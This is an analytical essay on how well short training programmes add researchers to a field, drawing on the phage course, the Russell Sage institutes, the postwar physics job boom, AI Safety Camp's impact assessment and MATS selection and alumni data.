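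Well over 400 students attended the course in 26 years. Of the 130 or so who took it in the first ten years it was offered, at least 30, or 23 per cent, became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir. Becoming recognised in those fields is a much stricter test than still being in research, and many of the other 100 presumably had good careers in other subjects. Thirty was also a large number for such a small field. Only eight people came to the first phage research meeting in 1947, about half as many as took the course that summer.

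We don't know how many of the 30 would have entered the field anyway. The memoir has no comparison group and concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. Someone who gives up three weeks of summer to learn phage techniques probably already intends to use them. But very few laboratories could have taught those techniques in 1945, whereas a rejected REU applicant can often find research elsewhere. The course therefore probably added some researchers to phage genetics but far fewer to science as a whole, since a biochemist who switched to phages would otherwise have remained a biochemist.

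### The Russell Sage summer institutes

Behavioural economists use findings from psychology to explain economic decisions, such as why people who want to save more for retirement fail to do so. The economist Nicholas Barberis recalls in *Richard Thaler and the Rise of Behavioral Economics* that only a handful of people worked on the subject in the 1980s, and that Thaler, Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein were almost the only economists among them. In 1994 the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, began funding a two-week summer institute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had the idea for the institute and ran the first one with Thaler and Camerer.

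The institute has usually met every two years since then, with about 30 places each time. By 2026 the teaching had shrunk to eight days. The call for applications, Russell Sage Foundation's *Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics* (2026), describes sessions on the field's principles, evidence and applications, and time for participants to discuss their own research ideas. The two organisers attend throughout and eight other economists visit, so there is about one teacher for every three students. Applicants must have finished at least one year of a doctorate or have received their doctorate within about the past two years, so, as at Cold Spring Harbor, they have already chosen research before they arrive.

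The Russell Sage Foundation's *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute*, a description of the grant, states that most leaders in the field were once students at the institute. An earlier article by the foundation names three of them: David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, then both at Harvard, and Terrance Odean at Berkeley. It also quotes Camerer's opinion that, dollar for dollar, no foundation has ever made a better investment in social science. Camerer is an expert, but he is hardly impartial because he helped to run the first institute. The institute would by now have offered about 450 places, but neither page gives the share of all former students who still work on behavioural economics.

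Even if most leaders did attend a course, that would not show that the course helped them become leaders. Suppose 40 doctoral students want to work in a new field, and ten of them will go on to lead it whether or not they take a course. If the organisers filled 30 places at random, the course would include seven or eight of the future leaders on average. If they were good at spotting talent, it might include nine. In that case, 90 per cent of the field's leaders would be alumni, even though the course had not changed anyone's career.

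The organisers try to spot talent. In the 2026 call, they ask referees about the applicant's approximate rank in the doctoral class, research potential and previous involvement in behavioural economics, and invite comparisons with past participants.

The institute's contribution is also hard to isolate because the field had other support. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had paid for Thaler to spend 1983–84 working with Kahneman, and the Russell Sage Foundation had spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics by the time of its earlier article. In 1991 Thaler and Robert Shiller founded a working group on behavioural finance, which gave researchers a regular place to present their work. Barberis thinks the institute probably played a major part in training the new generation, but says its exact impact is hard to measure.

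The class could be worth the money even if its effect is small. The 2026 grant is $199,998, or about $6,700 for each of 30 students. That works out to about $200,000 per additional researcher if the class produces one, or $40,000 if it produces five. The foundation could roughly estimate the actual number by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, although it would need many years of applicants.

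The courses people remember are also a biased sample, because a summer school for a field that never grew would have few famous alumni and probably no written history. The phage course and the Russell Sage institutes show that a very short course can accompany the rise of a field, but we can't tell from them how often such courses succeed.

### The boom and bust in American physics

American universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year just before the Second World War. According to Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, the number reached about 500 by 1951, stayed between 500 and 600 for the rest of the decade and then rose to about 1,600 by 1970. The number of universities awarding them grew from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

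Physicists were scarce for much of this time. At a job register run by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) at a New York conference in January 1960, openings outnumbered available physicists by at least four to one, according to Physics Today's *Placement Service* (1960). Within a decade, physicists outnumbered openings. The table combines figures from Hecht, Physics Today (2018) and historian David Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), which draws on AIP records.

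| Year | New physics doctorates | Jobs listed | People looking | People per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | not available | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | over 1,500 | 253 | 989 | 3.9 |
| 1970 | about 1,600 | 63 | 1,010 | 16 |
| 1971 | about 1,600 | 53 | 1,053 | 20 |

These ratios exaggerate how many physicists failed to find work, because employers also hired people outside the AIP's registers. In 1969, when the register's ratio was probably very poor, 30 per cent of job seekers with new doctorates had received no offers, so most had received at least one. Europhysics News (1971) describes an AIP survey of experienced physicists who had looked for a new job in 1970. Of the 202 who replied, 60 per cent were using their physics extensively, 32 per cent definitely were not and 7 per cent were underemployed. Its figure of nearly 40 per cent for those who had left physics seems to include the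 underemployed.

Many of these experienced physicists were not at fault. They included untenured assistant and associate professors, and staff at national laboratories, whose posts depended on research funding that had run out. By the standards of most fellowships they had already succeeded, since they had doctorates, publications and research jobs.

Auditors at the Department of Defense questioned whether the department was getting enough from the basic research it funded, and Congress restricted such spending in 1969. At the same time, students protested against military work on campus, the government ended draft deferments for graduate students, and the economy weakened. The number of new physics doctorates then dropped sharply. Kaiser puts the fall between the peak and 1980 at 47 per cent, while Hecht puts it at 37 per cent. Kaiser reports a fall of only 8 per cent for doctorates in all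 subjects.

Some of those who left physics did useful work elsewhere. Hecht describes physicists moving into optics, where lasers and fibre optics were growing quickly, and into the computer industry. But their training did not always make such moves easy. In 1970, Strassenburg reported complaints from industrial employers that new physicists were overspecialised and looked down on applied research.

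### How a shortage became a surplus

Kaiser compares the boom to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm feeds on itself and people stop checking the facts behind it. In the 1950s, two researchers who studied Soviet scientific education warned at length that it was hard to compare with America's. Officials and journalists ignored the warnings and repeated one figure, that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The figure was correct only if one counted degrees in engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. In physics, the United States had about twice as many graduates.

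After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, physicists and politicians used a supposed gap between the United States and the Soviet Union to argue for more funding. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities were awarding only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

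Forecasts disagreed about whether the growth would last. In 1964 the AIP projected a shortage of 20,000 physicists by 1970. A year later the economist Allan Cartter predicted that by 1968 universities, across all disciplines, would have more new doctorates than they needed for faculty growth (reproduced in Gruner, 1970). Cartter's forecast was much closer to what happened, and a surplus had arrived by 1970, but a student choosing a subject in 1965 could not easily have known which forecast to believe.

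The mistake happened again in 1986, when officials at the National Science Foundation began warning that the United States would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Their study projected the supply of scientists without considering demand. Physics enrolments rose during the 1980s, helped by military spending, and fell after the Cold War ended. By 2002 the number of new physics doctorates was 26 per cent below its 1990s peak.

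Biomedicine had this problem without a collapse in funding. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then largely stopped increasing it. Universities had expanded, so more scientists were competing for money that was no longer growing. The success rate for NIH research grant applications fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 20 per cent in 2006. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown had caused serious problems in the job market for researchers, and that the extra money had not fixed the long-standing drawbacks of a scientific career for young people.

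### Why training outruns posts

When funding for a field rises, established researchers spend much of the new money on students and junior staff, who do a large part of the research. The number of training places therefore rises almost at once. The trainees start looking for posts of their own about five years later, or later still if they first take temporary jobs. In a fast-growing field, most openings are new posts, and only a few come from retirements. If growth stops while the trainees are still studying, most of the openings they were counting on never appear.

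For example, suppose a field grows from 1,000 research posts to 2,000 over five years, adding 200 a year. Each year 3 per cent of researchers retire or leave, which opens another 30 to 54 posts. With roughly 250 openings a year, universities admit 250 students a year to doctorates that take five years. Then funding levels off and the field stays at 2,000 posts. The only openings now are the 60 a year left by the 3 per cent who retire or leave.

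Nobody has lost a job and the field is twice as big as it was, but openings have fallen by three-quarters. The 1,250 students already in training will compete for 300 posts over the next five years, so 950 of them will not get one. Stopping all admissions on the day growth ended would not help these students, because they are already enrolled. The people who joined last are no less able than those who joined five years earlier and found posts easily.

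Supervisors may not notice that they are training too many people. If 250 students finish each year in a field of 2,000 researchers, each researcher trains one student every eight years on average. But once the field stops growing, it can absorb only one student per researcher every 33 years.

A surplus of trainees can do less harm in real fields than in the example, because some never wanted a research post and others find good work in industry. But a surplus can also persist, because people who fail to find a permanent post often stay in temporary ones and compete with the next group of graduates. Physics Today attributes part of the growth in temporary postdoctoral jobs to the crash of the early 1970s. By 2004, 67 per cent of new physics doctorate holders expected to take such a job.

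Organisers of short fellowships can react much faster when growth stops. If the field in the example relied on six-month fellowships instead of doctorates, only 125 people would be in training at that point. About 30 posts would open in those six months, so 95 people would be left without one, a tenth as many as with doctorates. The organisers could then cut the next intake. This advantage disappears if most fellows go on to a doctorate, because they then face the same five-year wait.

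### Size, teachers and jobs to return to

The phage course and the Russell Sage institutes were much smaller than the physics boom. They took between 6 and about 30 people at a time, which was a lot for a new field but tiny compared with the wider job market. The number of scientists and engineers with doctorates in the United States grew from 45,000 in 1950 to about 106,000 by 1963, so a dozen or so phage students a year could not have produced a noticeable surplus. Physics departments were turning out 1,600 people a year who mostly wanted similar jobs.

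Students on the short courses also met the people creating their fields. Delbrück was the main instructor in the first three phage courses, and Thaler and Kahneman helped teach the first institute. They could tell newcomers which questions were worth pursuing and later help them meet collaborators. This kind of help is harder to provide in a rapidly growing graduate department. Physics Today reports that Berkeley's physics department became too large to hold its picnic anywhere on the university's grounds. However, poor supervision does not explain the physics crash, since experienced researchers lost their jobs too.

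The most important difference was probably that people on the short courses did not depend on the new field for a job. Stuart Mudd, the bacteriologist in the first phage class, and Szilard were already professors. A doctoral student who attends a Russell Sage institute can apply for ordinary posts in economics and do behavioural research in them. Both courses therefore mainly persuaded people to work on the new field in research posts they already had or could expect. A programme for newcomers with no post has a harder task, because its alumni can stay in the field only if someone creates jobs for them or they displace other candidates.

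Jobs in a new field are also less secure if they all depend on the same source of money. The lecture slides *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) give the military's share of funding for academic physics research as 96 per cent in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. A change of policy in one part of the government could therefore affect almost every physics department in the country at once.

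## AI Safety Camp: an attempt to count added researchers

Like the phage course, AI Safety Camp recruits people into a young field, but many of its participants have little research experience. They work part-time in small online teams for about three months. The camp began in 2018. In January 2024, the consultancy Arb Research estimated how many researchers the camp had added to AI safety. Arb could not find such an estimate for any similar programme.

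### How the camp works

Anyone with a project idea can apply to lead a team. The organisers check that the plan is reasonable and could plausibly reduce the risks from AI, and they help the lead improve it. Leads then interview applicants and pick their teams. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* ran from January to April 2026 and offered 27 public projects. It asked participants for 10 hours a week, so they could keep a job or continue a degree. One team planned to test whether AI agents collude in markets, another to make short videos about AI risk, and another to unite groups that campaign against the harms of AI.

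Leads do not have to be established researchers. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, argues in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a 2024 funding appeal by Remmelt and Linsefors, that leading one project is much easier than giving general mentorship. She adds that leads who do part of the work themselves largely make up for their inexperience. The camp can therefore grow without competing for the field's few well-known mentors. It had 32 participants, not counting leads, in its fourth edition and 130 in its ninth, in 2024. The tenth edition received 405 applications for its 32 projects.

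The camp is cheap partly because it pays few of its participants. The organisers worked unpaid on the ninth edition after running out of money for salaries. AI Safety Camp spent $189,000 on the tenth, in 2025, including $110,000 on salaries for three organisers and $76,000 on stipends for project leads and for people in low-income countries. When the organisers invited project leads for 2026, they had no money for stipends. AI Safety Camp then sought $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth edition and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead, with a charitable fund matching donations until the end of March 2026.

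### From 101 participants to eight

The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, disclose that both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the investigation, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. The assessment also presents Leech as a typical researcher the camp produced.

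Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which took place online between 2020 and 2022. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and anything that grew from it. They then checked these people's histories and removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

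They also surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four people called the camp pivotal in getting them to start work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Of the 24, 17 were working on AI safety or had a side project in it. An organiser who had only that figure could have reported that 71 per cent of alumni were in the field, more than four times the share who called the camp pivotal.

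Holton put the likely rate of added researchers at 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence, because he considered eight in 101 the most reasonable available figure. Counting all 21 would credit the camp with people who were already researchers. The survey rate is probably too high, since people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to reply. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 1.6 per cent, which is probably too low.

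To estimate the cost per added researcher, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The lower budget roughly matches a camp with two organisers paid for four months and no stipends. The higher one would cover three organisers for six months and a stipend for every participant. At a 10 per cent rate, for example, the lower budget would produce ten added researchers at $6,000 each. The table shows the results for all the rates.

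| Basis for the rate | Rate | Cost per added researcher, $60,000 budget | Cost per added researcher, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Same, without earlier research experience (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Called the camp pivotal (4 of 24 replies) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Same, counting everyone who did not reply as unaffected (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,400 | $187,000 |
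| Top of Holton's range | 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Bottom of Holton's range | 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |

The assessment's summary gives only the two middle results from Holton's range, $12,000 and $30,000, and the organisers repeated these in their funding appeal. Later spending was roughly in line with them. If the tenth edition had five participants per project, as the ninth did, about 160 people took part. If 5 to 10 per cent of them became added researchers, the edition's $189,000 produced 8 to 16, at a cost of about $12,000 to $24,000 each.

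These figures leave out the participants' own time. Fourteen weeks at 10 hours a week is 140 hours per person, or 14,000 hours for 100 people. That comes to between 1,400 and 2,800 hours for each added researcher, roughly a year of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $28,000 to $56,000, which on most of these estimates is more than the camp itself spends per added researcher. Not all of this is a loss, since participants presumably learn something even if they never become researchers.

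### Would the eight have published anyway?

Holton's range of 5 to 10 per cent is too narrow. With eight cases in 101, chance alone gives a 70 per cent interval of about 6 to 11 per cent and a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 15 per cent. His range is about as wide as the 70 per cent interval, so it barely allows for the possibility that he and Yagudin misjudged some of the eight cases.

Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group, so they could easily have overcounted the researchers the camp added. Like any before-and-after comparison, theirs would count a master's student who was going to start a doctorate and publish anyway. Excluding people with research experience does not solve this, since beginners may be just as determined to enter the field. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (Steiner, 2022), an evaluation that the organisers did not commission, found that participants were already skilled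 and had typically been thinking about alignment for one to three years. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that people who seem to have changed course after the camp may not have needed it.

A first publication is also weak evidence that someone will stay in research. The assessment appeared less than four years after the fourth camp and less than two years after the sixth. If the eight leave research at the rates that Kwiek and Szymula found across the sciences, five or six of them will still be publishing five years after their first paper. Each lasting researcher would then cost about one and a half times as much as each new one. More of the eight could leave, because those rates exclude people who published only one paper.

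Other errors make the count too low. The filter removes experienced machine-learning researchers who move into safety because of the camp, even though they are a gain for the field, just as the biochemists who took up phages were a gain for molecular biology. The count can also miss people who go into policy or start an organisation. Marcel Mir, a law graduate who joined the ninth camp, described it as a way into AI governance and was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels.

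The method also leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but started sooner because of the camp. In comments on the fundraiser for AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition, three alumni estimated that without the camp they would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, thought it plausible that he would never have started. If ten in every hundred participants start a year sooner, the field gains ten years of work, as much as from one added researcher who stays for a decade. But people who comment on a fundraising page are unlikely to be typical participants, so the actual share who start sooner is unknown.

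The camp could measure its effect more easily than most programmes because it turns away so many applicants. If 20 per cent of unsuccessful applicants later worked in the field, compared with 28 per cent of participants, an evaluator would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The camp could reach that number in three or four editions. The project leads would have to cooperate, since each of them chooses a team by different standards. They could name more suitable applicants than they have room for and let the organisers draw lots.

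### When a researcher has attended several programmes

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual AI safety researchers. They roughly calculated that the fund pays about $80,000 a year to support a researcher, or $53,000 when the grant is for learning new skills. They took $40,000 as the cost of creating a new researcher and tentatively concluded that doing so was slightly more valuable than funding a typical existing project. They added that this would be wrong if the field was short of money rather than people, because nobody could pay the new researchers.

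Ryan Kidd of MATS, a selective full-time AI safety programme, objected that the two options are not real alternatives, since a funder cannot support good researchers unless someone has trained them. Kidd thought that a shortage of training and mentorship limited the field more than a shortage of money. Some MATS alumni began at AI Safety Camp, which makes it hard to say which programme added them. If someone needed both programmes, the cost of adding that person is the combined cost of both places.

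Kidd also pointed out that several MATS alumni said the camp had helped them learn to lead research. The assessment leaves out this benefit because Holton and Yagudin assumed that established researchers gain nothing from the camp. If people who can supervise others are scarce, training one more could be worth more than adding several newcomers.

### Counting researchers or valuing their work

Thomas Kwa, who thought funders might have good reasons for declining to support the camp, argued that Arb should have added up the value of everything alumni go on to produce instead of counting researchers, because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. Suppose a camp is credited with adding ten researchers, nine of whom each do work worth 1 unit while the tenth does work worth 20. If the tenth would have entered the field anyway, the number of added researchers falls by 10 per cent,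 but the value of their work falls by 69 per cent.

Kwa doubted that recent camps had produced much. Only two of the papers the organisers listed dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a leading conference. Bushnaq, who had donated €5,000 to the camp, replied that the list contained only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen, and that papers were a poor guide to the programme's quality. Linsefors agreed that the most successful alumni matter a great deal, but said that most of the camp's value lies in what people learn, which shows up in their later work. She was less sure how many of the most successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp.

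Her point about the papers is reasonable, because three months of part-time work is very little time to finish one. But her reply also makes the missing comparison group more important. If most of the value comes from a few people's later careers, an evaluator has to know what those people would have done without the camp, and their own answers are weak evidence of that.

Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of alumni research, which they considered too difficult. In the discussion afterwards, Holton tried a measure that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, uses to compare programmes. It counts years of research, adjusted for quality and for how soon they happen. Holton first assumed that each added researcher costs $30,000 and does ten such years of work, which gives 333 years per $1 million. Joel Becker objected that the Center discounts each later year by 20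 per cent, so that even an endless career is worth only five years, and counts an engineer's work as a tenth of a scientist's. Holton then counted ten years of work as 4.5 years, assumed that half of the added researchers become scientists and ignored the rest. The result fell to about 75 years per $1 million, and a three-year delay before people start work would halve that.

The estimate fell by a factor of almost nine without any new information about the alumni. Valuing output is the better aim in principle, but here the answer depended almost entirely on the assumptions. Counting researchers is cruder but easier to check.

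Critics also doubted that results from earlier camps were a good guide to later ones. Oliver Habryka, who assessed an application from the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was unexcited by almost all of the proposed projects and thought the research leads were much weaker than in past years. Habryka therefore gave little weight to the camp's record. Linsefors answered that this was one person's opinion, that experts would disagree about which projects were useless, and that newcomers can learn from a mediocre project. Both may be right, since a project can teach someone a lot even if the research itself isn't worth doing. But newcomers may learn less about choosing good questions from a lead who hasn't learned to choose them. AI Safety Camp has since said that it will examine the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously.

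The rate from the fourth to sixth camps also may not hold for the 2026 camp because some newer projects involve campaigning or making videos, and people who do these well may have no reason to become researchers. Nor do the organisers regard every research job as a success. They list a post at OpenAI among their alumni's achievements, yet consider positions there harmful on balance. Holton and Yagudin assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm, so their count would treat an alumnus who joined OpenAI's safety team as a gain.

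## MATS: alumni careers and what selection can predict

Some alumni of AI Safety Camp go on to MATS, a more selective programme in which fellows do research with a mentor. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Their mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, a guide for applicants, mentors meet fellows for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan their work and get past obstacles.

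Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. About 80 per cent of those who applied in recent cohorts got one, and MATS says about 75 per cent of all fellows continue. Most fellows therefore spend roughly 9 to 15 months in the programme, so their later careers are poor evidence of what a twelve-week programme can achieve. MATS also pays far more than the camp, offering $6,400 a month for winter 2027 plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

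MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. The fifth, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and the tenth, in summer 2026, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added an autumn programme so it could run three a year. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026, when MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

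### What alumni report

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which took place in summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, with 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent doing independent research.

The 78 per cent is about 56 people. The share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the 85 or so who did not reply were working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. It is probably below 78 per cent, since people who have left the field are less likely to reply. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be working on alignment, the overall share would be 57 per cent.

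Over a third of those working on alignment had no employer, and some of them may not have been able to continue for long. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Counting only jobs and internships, somewhere between 22 and 76 per cent of all alumni were working on alignment.

Sixty-eight per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. MATS also reports that 78 per cent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Since only 68 per cent had published, the 78 per cent is presumably a share of that group. It also combines two different answers, and someone who chose "possibly" may have thought it quite likely that the work would have appeared anyway.

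A newer figure covers more people. MATS's call for applications for winter 2027 and its home page both report that 75 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Both are aimed at applicants, and neither explains how MATS traced its alumni or counted those it could not find.

Most of these alumni also finished the programme recently. About 65 per cent of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by January 2026 took part after summer 2023. The 75 per cent figure for MATS alumni is not unusually high or low compared with the rates at which Kwiek and Szymula found scientists still publishing after two to five years. The comparison is loose because alumni who move to another branch of AI research count as having left AI safety, whereas Kwiek and Szymula would count them as still in science.

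MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that the replies come disproportionately from successful and engaged alumni. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff. According to the accompanying text, connections and credentials dominate and alumni mention skills less often, but skills were the most common single answer.

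The same survey's figures on employers are too inconsistent to use. In one group of 18 alumni, 94 per cent were recorded as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company.

### Why recent cohorts seem to publish less

MATS also tracks its alumni's publications, a measure that does not depend on who answers a survey. The table uses data from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, whose cohort labels appear to separate fellows who took the extension from those who did not.

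| Programme | Published, no extension | Published, with extension | Published, all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| Sixth (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| Seventh (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| Ninth (winter 2025–26) | 12 of 87 | not yet available | 14% |

By MATS's estimate, fellows from the sixth programme had had about two years to publish, and those from the ninth only about six months. The ninth group had also not had time to complete an extension. The fall from 77 to 14 per cent therefore does not mean that MATS has become worse at choosing or training people. A fair comparison would use the share of each cohort that published within, say, twelve months of starting, which MATS could calculate from the dates of the papers.

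Across the fifth to eighth programmes, 75 per cent of fellows with an extension had published, compared with 59 per cent of those without. The extension gives fellows more time to finish a paper, but MATS awards it to those who have already shown promise, so these figures cannot show how much of the gap is due to the extra time.

The tracker also gives some idea of how unrepresentative the 2025 survey was. All ten respondents from the fifth programme had published something, but the tracker has publications for only 65 per cent of the 51 people it lists under that programme. It lists repeat attendees only under their latest programme. Part of the gap may come from respondents counting work that the tracker leaves out. For the sixth programme the figures are close, at 74 per cent in the survey and 76 per cent in the tracker.

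### Were the fellows already headed for AI safety?

Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of the programme. She points to the 2024 survey, in which 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. She reasons that people this motivated would probably have gone into alignment research anyway.

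The stipend answer is weaker evidence than she suggests. Being willing to work unpaid for a summer shows that someone wants to do research, but they may still fail to find a mentor or a job. But her broader point is sound, because MATS admits about one applicant in eighteen, many of its fellows have graduate degrees, and nobody has published figures on what happened to the applicants it rejected.

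Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that adding people who would never have been hired otherwise is secondary. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants. Kidd argues that these applicants would not come if they had a better option, such as an immediate job offer from an AI safety organisation.

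That argument shows only that MATS was their best option that summer. They might still have found a job six months later. Kidd has also said that such people would otherwise probably apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If he is right, many fellows would have worked in the field for at least a while without MATS, though with less supervision. In an earlier statement, however, MATS judged that most fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning regardless. In that case, the programme's main contribution would be to move some of them from other AI work into safety.

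As at AI Safety Camp, earlier starts add up. If 75 of 100 fellows each enter the field six months earlier, the field gains about 37 years of work. But the only published figures on speed are about publications. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters notes that an evaluator could directly measure how long fellows take to get a first job and compare that with unsuccessful applicants.

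The cost of an added researcher depends heavily on what those applicants went on to do. For summer 2027, MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing per fellow, $43,200 in total. If 75 per cent of fellows end up in the field and 65 per cent would have done so anyway, each added researcher costs $432,000. If 70 per cent would have done so anyway, the cost doubles to $864,000. These figures leave out housing, staff, mentors' time and the extension, but some of the money pays for research that may be valuable whoever does it.

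### What applications reveal about performance

How similar the fellows and the unsuccessful applicants were depends on how much MATS can learn from an application. MATS (2026) examined this in 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. The page lists no author, although it draws on internal records of applications, mentors' ratings and alumni publications. It has some inconsistencies, such as different sample sizes for the same analysis, so it is best read as working notes.

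In summer 2026, MATS first used a language model to screen applicants. For those applying to do experimental research, it then used a model to grade research skills, technical ability and soft skills. MATS combined these grades into one score, with weights of 50, 35 and 15 per cent, and sent about 600 people with the highest scores to the final stage. There they applied to individual mentors or groups of mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 applicants on a waiting list.

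Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows, so the tests of what selection can predict use data from earlier programmes. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used applicants' education, coding test results and levels of experience to predict mentors' ratings of them during the programme. From the eighth programme on, it also used reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. Application data explained 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in the seventh programme, 34 per cent in the eighth and 26 per cent in the ninth. These figures come from the analysis's table, but its text gives all three as below 25 per cent.

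Even these figures are probably too high, because adding any trait to such a model, even a random number, raises the share of variation it explains. The models seem to have used five traits for the seventh programme and nine for the other two. With 55 to 67 fellows in each group, the same number of random traits would explain about 9, 14 and 17 per cent of the variation. The standard correction reduces the figures to zero, 23 and 12 per cent.

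The ratings also have weaknesses. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these four scores. Because there are nearly as many mentors as fellows, it is also hard to tell whether a high score reflects a strong fellow or a generous mentor. Applications cannot predict a mentor's generosity, so some of the variation they leave unexplained is not a failure of selection.

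Applications did somewhat better at predicting publications. In 72 to 78 per cent of pairs of one fellow who later published and one who did not, the model gave the fellow who published a higher predicted chance of doing so. MATS cautions that this result is probably optimistic, because it built and tested the model on the same small groups. The most useful single predictor in the eighth and ninth programmes was the reviewers' score for earlier publications. Some of what alumni publish therefore probably reflects who MATS admitted.

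### The coding test and range restriction

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores on MATS's coding test, made by CodeSignal, predicted admission but not performance.

| Programme | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
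| Ninth | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

A useless test would give 50 per cent in the second column. In the third column, a correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rise exactly in step with test scores, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The three correlations average −0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.23 to 0.05. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

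But mentors can only rate people who got in. A trait that helps applicants get in varies less among those admitted than among all applicants, which usually weakens its correlation with later performance. This effect, called range restriction, appears in the combined score used in summer 2026. Across the whole applicant pool, an applicant ranked by a mentor outscored one ranked by no mentor 82 per cent of the time. In the final stage, after most low scorers had been removed, the figure was 68 per cent. The 82 per cent figure is also somewhat inflated, because MATS used the score itself to decide who reached the final stage.

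Selection can distort a correlation further when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 10 for coding and out of 10 for research ability, and admits everyone with a total of at least 14. An applicant with 5 for coding needs at least 9 for research, while one with 10 for coding can get in with 4. Among those admitted, the weaker coders will tend to be better researchers, even if the two abilities are unrelated among all applicants. Mentors who value both abilities equally might then see no advantage in high coding scores.

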